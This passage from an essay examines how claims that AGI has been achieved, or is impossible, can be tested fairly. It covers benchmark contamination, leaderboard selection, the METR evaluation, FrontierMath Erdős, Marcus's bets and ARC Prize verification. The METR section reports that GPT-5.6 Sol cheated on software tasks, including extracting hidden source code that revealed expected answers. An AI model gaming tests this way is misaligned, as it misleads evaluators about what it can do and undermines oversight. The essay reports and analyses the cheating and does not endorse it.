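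Those 31 problems are 6.2 per cent of the benchmark, so memorisation may have added several points to GPT-5.2's score. Overly strict tests took points away elsewhere, and the total does not show how far the two errors cancelled out.

Direct checks for contamination don't work well. Landgrebe and Smith cite a review of 55 studies which found that no detection method is reliable for every kind of leak and every kind of model. A better check is to write new questions. In ExploitBench, a model must turn known security flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100 per cent on the original version but 39.0 per cent on a new one that used only flaws from June to August 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 78.5 to 5.5 per cent.

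Astra's score of 39 per cent is much better evidence of how it handles an unfamiliar flaw, and it still scores higher than the older model. Memory didn't necessarily produce the other 61 of Astra's 100 points, because the new flaws may also be harder to exploit.

### Whether cheating counts

METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, by giving it software tasks that take skilled people from a few minutes to a day or more. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same kind of harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The time horizon estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated attempts that involved cheating.

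| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which is sensible for an employer who wants to know which jobs the model will do properly. But a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it honestly, so the 11.3-hour figure may understate what the model could do. Counting the attempts as successes is worse, because finding a hidden answer is a different skill from writing the program.

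Leaving out the attempts in which the model cheated removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, so it isn't a neutral choice. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, so a few attempts can move the estimate by days.

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of its rivals, based on the general trend and the model's other benchmark scores. OpenAI supplied some of those scores and had the right to review METR's post before publication, though METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

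### Publishing the best result

A leaderboard can mislead even if every test on it is fair. On Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Landgrebe and Smith describe a study that found some companies privately entered many versions of a model and published only the best result.

If a company enters ten equally good versions, and chance typically moves each rating up or down by 10 points (one standard deviation), the highest rating will on average be 15 points above the versions' true level.

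Launch announcements give companies similar opportunities. OpenAI's table for Astra reports each model's best score at any level of reasoning effort. The Next Web reports that Fortune compared archived copies of the announcement and found that five figures had changed after publication. Astra's rate of false statements on one test went from 4.2 to 2 per cent and back to 4.2. The FrontierMath score of a rival, Claude Fable 5.1, fell from 87.8 to 78 and then rose to 83. Some of the changes favoured rivals. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few points between runs, which is a reason to publish the range instead of one number.

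The same problem affects mathematical discoveries. In August OpenAI announced that Astra had made ten advances on open problems. OpenAI acknowledged that it had tried other major problems without success, but did not say how many. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* says "the missing number is the denominator". Ten successes in 12 attempts would suggest much greater mathematical ability than ten in 1,000.

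### Do the flaws defeat the evidence?

Landgrebe and Smith, who hold that nobody can model human intelligence, cite several of these faults in reply to critics who use benchmarks to argue against them. They conclude that the audits "substantially weaken the empirical case for general intelligence", but concede that a flawed test doesn't show that machines lack the ability.

The concession is right, and the rest of the conclusion is fair for particular scores, such as 80.9 per cent on SWE-bench Verified. But Landgrebe and Smith treat every flaw in a test as a reason to think less of the machines. They mention tests that reject correct repairs without considering that such tests understate ability. Correcting the errors in FrontierMath raised the scores, which shows that this can matter.

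They also contrast scores above 70 per cent on SWE-bench Verified with about 23 per cent on SWE-bench Pro, while allowing that the second test is harder. Scores on SWE-bench Pro have since risen. Even if a model passed every broken task and none of those passes counted, a score of 80.3 per cent would still include about 50 points from sound tasks, more than twice the original score. Contamination might explain part of the rise, though OpenAI's checks found fewer and milder cases than in SWE-bench Verified.

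Landgrebe and Smith's better argument is about distribution shift, which even a perfect benchmark can't rule out. This limits what a score proves, but it gives no reason to think the score is false. They go further and predict that machines will fail if testers keep writing new questions and withhold them from training.

### Problems that nobody had solved

Open problems in mathematics make a good test of Landgrebe and Smith's prediction, as long as they really are open, because a model can't memorise a solution that doesn't exist yet. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that an OpenAI vice president claimed in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website listing these problems, replied that the solutions were already in the literature. He had marked the problems as open only because he didn't know of a solution,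 and GPT-5 had found the papers.

Bloom later helped to build a stricter test, described in *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026). He selected 68 conjectures from 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Each model gets one attempt per problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours.

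Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reported the first results in September. Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, and four other models solved none. With further attempts and larger budgets, Astra solved 5, at a total cost of more than $220,000. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 between them by 29 October. Many of those solutions appeared in a release of over 700 proofs by OpenAI. The training data of every model Epoch had tested ended before anyone published a solution to any of the 68.

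Two out of 68 is a low score, but Bloom chose problems whose solutions would deserve a paper in a leading journal. Having to write proofs in Lean also makes the test harder than ordinary mathematics. An earlier AI proof about one of Erdős's problems took 18 pages in English and 1.2 million lines in Lean, largely because Lean's library lacked a result that the English version could cite. A model might therefore find a proof but run out of money while translating it. Like any proof checker, Lean also can't confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, so people have to check that themselves.

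These solutions contradict Landgrebe and Smith's prediction, at least in mathematics. Astra surely used techniques from its training data, as mathematicians use what they have read, but the data didn't contain the complete proofs. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that mathematics follows explicit rules and that their prediction was about the changing, unpredictable world of people. That distinction is reasonable, but it narrows their prediction.

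*The Impossible Test* (Noever and McKee, 2024) gave models 675 unsolved problems, with "I don't know" as the only correct choice. The best models chose it about 69 per cent of the time. The score may measure whether a model admits ignorance, but a model that had solved one of the problems would lose a mark for giving the answer.

### No failures in a hundred tasks

Suppose that a test avoids all these faults and a system passes every task. We still can't conclude that it never fails. If its true failure rate is p, and the tasks are independent, the chance that it passes n tasks in a row is

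(1 − p)ⁿ.

To find the highest failure rate that a perfect run leaves plausible, set this chance to 5 per cent and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If a system completes n tasks without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

A perfect score on 100 tasks supports a claim that a system fails less than 3 per cent of the time, but not a much stronger claim. A system with a 3 per cent failure rate would still get a perfect score in about one run out of 21. An assistant that failed at that rate and did 50 tasks a day would make seven or eight mistakes in a five-day week. To support a claim of less than one failure in 1,000, a developer needs about 3,000 tasks without a failure.

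Astra's best run on ARC-AGI-3, for example, scored 99.9 per cent. It must have finished all 55 games, since missing only the last level of one ten-level game would have cost it 0.3 points. The rule then puts its failure rate on new games of the same kind below about 5 per cent. This limit should be somewhat higher, because the run was the best of six at different levels of reasoning effort.

The tasks also have to be independent. If a test of 100 tasks consists of ten versions of each of ten problems, and a system that can solve one version of a problem can solve all ten, the test in effect contains only ten tasks. A perfect score then leaves a failure rate of up to 26 per cent plausible.

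The limit also applies only to the task distribution the testers sampled from, so 100 invoices completed without error are almost no evidence of how an office assistant would handle telephone calls.

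## Testing impossibility and achievement claims together

In 2019 Landgrebe and Smith described the kind of conversation with a machine that would be strong evidence of AGI. Few people on either side of the debate have said in advance what would count as evidence, so people argue about whether each new success or failure counts. Agreeing on a procedure beforehand would prevent many of these arguments, and the same procedure works for both impossibility and achievement claims.

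### One experiment for two claims

Roli and colleagues claim that no algorithm can discover a new use for an object. If a company claims that its robot already improvises as well as people do, one experiment can test both claims.

1. *State each claim in full.* The capability is opening sealed containers with unfamiliar tools. Roli and colleagues' claim covers every robot that runs on algorithms, at any date. The company's claim covers one robot today. The resources are ten minutes per container and no human help.
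2. *Name the refuting result in advance.* Roli and colleagues are wrong if a robot finds uses that nobody programmed or described, more often than luck would explain. The company is wrong if its robot opens fewer containers than typical adults do.
3. *Fix the test, the harness and the judge.* An engineer builds 100 new tools and keeps them secret until the day. Adults and robots get the same tools and the same time, and both sides accept the judge.
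4. *Use one pass mark.* The same result counts as an open container for adults and robots, whichever side it helps.

Suppose the adults open 80 containers on average, the robot opens 40, and a second robot that moves at random opens 3. Both claims are false, because the robot did far better than the random one but far worse than people. If the robot had opened only 2, the company would be wrong, and Roli and colleagues' claim could still be true, but the result wouldn't prove it. If it had opened 85, Roli and colleagues would be wrong, and the company would have good evidence that its robot has this one ability.

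If Roli and colleagues want to exclude problems that somebody else has set, they should restrict their claim at step 2, before they know the result.

### What each claim commits its author to

Anyone who claims that a system is AGI is claiming that it has every ability their own definition requires. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, defines AGI as a system with all human cognitive capabilities, including the ability to devise something like general relativity. Marcus says in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* that he defines it the same way. By this definition, a claim of AGI is false if the system clearly falls below the stated standard for even one ability. A single wrong answer doesn't show this, since people make mistakes too. A definition that requires only "most" tasks allows some failures. A claim that a system can solve every problem can be rejected without testing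 because, as Majumdar points out, some problems are undecidable.

Anyone who claims that AI cannot have some ingredient of intelligence must predict that AI will fail every task they say needs that ingredient, so one verified success refutes the claim. They can reply that the task didn't need the ingredient, but then they can no longer cite people's success at the same task as evidence that people have it.

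To be consistent, a judge must also treat both possible results of a test as evidence. Suppose she thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a robot can improvise. She expects it to pass a test 90 per cent of the time if it can improvise and 30 per cent of the time if it can't. A pass should raise her estimate to 75 per cent, and a failure should lower it to 12.5 per cent. A sceptic who would cite the failure but ignore the pass is inconsistent, and so is a developer who would do the reverse.

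Repeated failure is good evidence about the systems that failed, but it is weaker evidence about systems built differently and doesn't prove impossibility. In March 2026 every leading model scored below 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, and six months later Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the stricter harness.

Some claims make no prediction. If a critic says that a machine lacks "real" understanding but doesn't expect it to get anything wrong as a result, no experiment can test the claim, although it may still matter to philosophers. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus title one part of their case "Statistical approximation ≠ general intelligence", which is hard to test as it stands. But they also say that people confuse high benchmark scores with real-world flexibility, which testers can measure by giving a system unfamiliar work.

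### Marcus's bets

In 2022 Elon Musk predicted that AGI would most likely arrive by 2029, and Gary Marcus offered to bet $100,000 against it. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, give the terms. An AI would have to manage at least three of five tasks:

- follow a film and explain the characters' conflicts and motives
- do the same for a novel
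- cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
- turn published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

Vivek Wadhwa matched the stake, and other supporters raised the pool to $500,000. Musk had not replied when the article appeared.

Two years later, Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025. Marcus challenged him again in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, and an investor offered to raise the stake to $10 million. The challenge didn't include a way to measure "smarter". *2025 in AI predictions* later graded a similar forecast by Musk "mostly false" and noted that AI's uneven abilities made the forecast hard to evaluate.

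Marcus did reach an agreement with Miles Brundage, the former OpenAI researcher. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, set ten tasks, of which AI must be able to do eight by the end of 2027. They dropped cooking, because the bet excludes physical work, and kept the other four tasks from 2022. The six new ones are:

- writing accurate obituaries and short biographies
- learning almost any new video game within hours
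- writing persuasive legal briefs without invented cases
- writing Pulitzer-calibre books
- writing Oscar-calibre screenplays
- making Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries

If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice, and if Marcus loses, he gives $2,000 to one of Brundage's choice. At those odds, Brundage would need to be more than about 91 per cent sure of winning to expect to come out ahead. Both have promised to donate their stakes whoever wins, so the money matters less than these terms suggest.

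The terms are much better than those of 2022. They allow about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks per task, and some tailoring but not ten separate systems. An amendment defines success in mathematics as formalising 20 out of 20 papers from different fields, using only proofs that build on existing libraries. This standard is strict because a system that succeeds with 95 per cent of such papers would pass only about 36 per cent of the time.

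Other terms remain vague. The code must be "reliably" bug-free, but the terms set no numerical threshold. AI can fail only two tasks, so it must succeed at one or more of the three prize-level ones. The judges may take months to decide, but scientists often need years to recognise that a discovery has changed their field.

Marcus and Brundage agreed to choose judges together but named none in their announcement. The bet is still open. Early in 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83 per cent chance of winning. Astra has since learned unfamiliar puzzle games and helped to formalise a long proof, but neither is the test that the bet describes. If Marcus wins, he will have been right about timing, since he claims that AGI won't arrive this decade, not that it is impossible.

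### The OpenAI–Microsoft panel

For several years, a claim of AGI had direct financial consequences. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology were due to change once OpenAI achieved AGI, and according to Fortune (2025), OpenAI alone could decide when it had. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early.

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. OpenAI (2025) listed the terms that depended on the panel's verdict. Microsoft's exclusive rights would last until AGI, and revenue sharing would last until the panel verified it. Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods would end at verification or in 2030, whichever came first. The announcement did not name the panel members, define AGI, or specify a test or pass mark.

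*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the definition of AGI developed. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In December 2024, The Information reported that a private agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft instead defined it as systems that could generate the maximum profits due to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. Profit is easier to measure than intelligence but is a poor test of it, because a narrow product could earn $100 billion and a very capable system could earn little if competitors offered the same thing cheaply.

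On 27 April 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison infers that the AGI clause is gone, and The Decoder also reports this. The panel therefore seems to have lost its purpose before it had a declaration to judge. When Brockman said in September that for him personally AGI had arrived, the payments no longer depended on whether he was right.

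The panel would have been useful even if it had never found that AGI had been achieved, because its members would have had to choose a standard for AGI. But it could only check a declaration that OpenAI had already made. A panel meant to treat both sides alike would also hear evidence when the developer had a reason not to declare AGI.

### ARC Prize's verification rules

ARC Prize's rules, unlike the panel and the open bet, have already produced results. Its published policy covers most of step 3. Testers run leading commercial models on hidden tasks, label the harness and give the models no web search. They publish results within 30 days of a model's public release and don't let sponsors delay publication.

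Commercial models run on their makers' servers, so ARC Prize can't keep the tasks it uses to test them completely secret. It calls this set of tasks "semi-private" and requires the companies not to retain the data. It reserves a fully private set for its competition. In ARC-AGI-2, an earlier version made of static puzzles, each set has 120 tasks, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

ARC Prize also compares scores on public and hidden tasks. Developers can practise on the public tasks, so if hidden scores start to approach public scores, the hidden tasks may have leaked. For outside submissions to its ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard, ARC Prize accepts a new score only if the public and hidden scores are within 3 percentage points. The margin is 15 points for ARC-AGI-3, where the public games are harder.

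In November 2026, the policy capped the cost of a run on hidden tasks at $10,000, but the Astra runs that ARC Prize reported cost between $17,332 and $49,791. There may be a good reason for the difference, but a developer whose model did badly under the cap could fairly object to it.

ARC Prize reported that Astra needed fewer actions than people in ARC-AGI-3. Before the launch, the organisation had expected AI to keep needing more, even when it solved a game. It had also said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not change its standard when it declined to call Astra AGI in September. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age that there will probably never be a single test for AGI, because of the word "general". Failing one test can still refute a claim of AGI if the definition includes the ability that the test measures.

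### What would count against each argument

The table applies the second step to the impossibility arguments above and to two weaker claims about timing and self-improvement. The observations are proposals, except where an author has named one.

| Argument | Strength claimed | What would count against it | Has it happened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halting problem and Rice's theorem | Mathematically impossible, for an all-powerful mind | Nothing, because the theorems are true | No, but superintelligence needn't be all-powerful |
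| Lucas and Penrose on Gödel's theorem | Mathematically impossible, for any machine | No test result, because some machine can prove anything a person can | No, the objections are logical |
| No free lunch | Mathematically impossible, for any learner | A learner that beats chance on new real-world cases | Yes, in image recognition and elsewhere |
| Van Rooij and colleagues' Ingenia theorem | Intractable by training on data | A trained system that matches people across a whole ability, such as language | Partly, in short text conversations |
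| Schlereth's Infinite Choice Barrier | Mathematically impossible, under stated conditions | Human-level results on problems he has named in advance | No |
| Landgrebe and Smith on modelling | Mathematically impossible, for any computer | Hours of unscripted talk with a machine that sees and speaks | No, though text tests contradict their forecast of quick detection |
| Roli and colleagues on affordances | Impossible for any algorithm | An unprogrammed use of a newly built object | Partly, in a simulated game |
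| Jaeger on goals | "Extremely unlikely" with present methods | Machines that match people when given an open-ended brief | No |
| Denning on tacit knowledge | Perhaps impossible for ever | Expert performance in a skill that nobody can explain | Partly, at intermediate level in table tennis |
| Stiefel and Coggan on energy | Highly unlikely on present types of chip | A robot that builds a footpath using ordinary amounts of power | No |
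| Dettmers on chips | Won't happen, with scaling over by the end of 2027 | AGI, or large gains from scaling after 2027 | Too early, but scores were still rising in September 2026 |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders on ten steps | Less than 1% likely by 2043 | Transformative AGI by 2043 | No |
| Arle on a ceiling | Current AI is near the upper limit | Machines far ahead of the best people on most cognitive tasks | No, though combined scores are still rising |
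| Lerchner's abstraction barrier | Impossible by computation alone, as a hypothesis | A useful new basic concept formed from raw measurements | No |
| Thorstad and Chollet on an intelligence explosion | Unsupported (Thorstad) or impossible (Chollet) | Ever-faster doublings with staff and chips held fixed | No |

A "no" in the last column is only weak support for an argument, because in several cases nobody has run the test. The entries marked "partly" are the most likely to cause disputes. For example, Denning could say that intermediate table tennis is far from mastery, and a critic could say that Denning claimed machines couldn't acquire such skills at all. Both readings are possible because Denning didn't say in advance how good a machine would have to be.

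### Shifting definitions

People often complain that sceptics change their definition after every success. The research firm Forrester makes this complaint about Marcus in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Marcus helped develop the definition of AGI based on a well-educated adult, but when Huang declared in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, Marcus cited the ten tasks from his bet. Forrester objects that several of those tasks look more like superintelligence.

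The complaint is partly fair, because someone with more than one published standard can choose a harder one after seeing a result. Marcus has now endorsed at least three, counting Hassabis's, and a system could meet one and fail the others. But he published the tasks in December 2024, so he didn't invent them to exclude Astra.

Forrester's claim that AGI has arrived has a similar problem. In 2025, Forrester defined AGI by three abilities: learning, collaboration and tool-building. It now says that Astra barely passes the threshold for two of them and that current models collaborate unreliably. Its claim relies on its standard for "competent AGI", which requires less than the general definition. Under the consistency rule, Forrester may claim that Astra is competent AGI in its own sense, but not that Astra meets the full definition.

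People sometimes have good reasons to change a standard, for example when a test turns out to be too easy. They should first record the result under the old standard, then state the new claim separately with its own date. ARC Prize does roughly this when it releases a new version of its benchmark and keeps the earlier scores.

### Known targets

Once a target is public, developers will train for it. Keeping the questions secret helps, but a developer who knows the type of question can still write thousands of similar ones to train on.

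Special training weakens achievement claims more than it weakens refutations of impossibility claims. If a company trains a robot on a million sealed containers and it then opens new ones with new tools, we learn little about whether it can cook or mend a bicycle. But the result still refutes the claim that no algorithm could ever open new containers with new tools, as long as nobody gave the robot the answers. For an achievement claim, testers should choose some of the tasks at the last minute from the whole range that the definition covers.

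### Interested judges

Judges can have a financial or professional stake in the result. When OpenAI alone could declare that AGI had been achieved, the decision affected its own contract. ARC Prize receives money from AI companies, five of which began sponsoring it when it launched its verification programme. It discloses its donors and requires staff with an interest in a company to stay out of decisions about that company's results. An academic panel reviews its methods, but not every result.

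Marcus and Brundage require both sides to agree on the judges, so each side can veto a judge it considers biased. But the two sides could deadlock, so naming the judges at the start would have been safer.

Blind marking would reduce the effect of any remaining bias. For the obituary task, judges could receive 50 obituaries by journalists and 50 by an AI system, in random order and without bylines, and mark every factual error. They would find it hard to hold the AI system to a stricter standard because they wouldn't know which obituaries it wrote. For proofs, a proof checker could do most of the judging.
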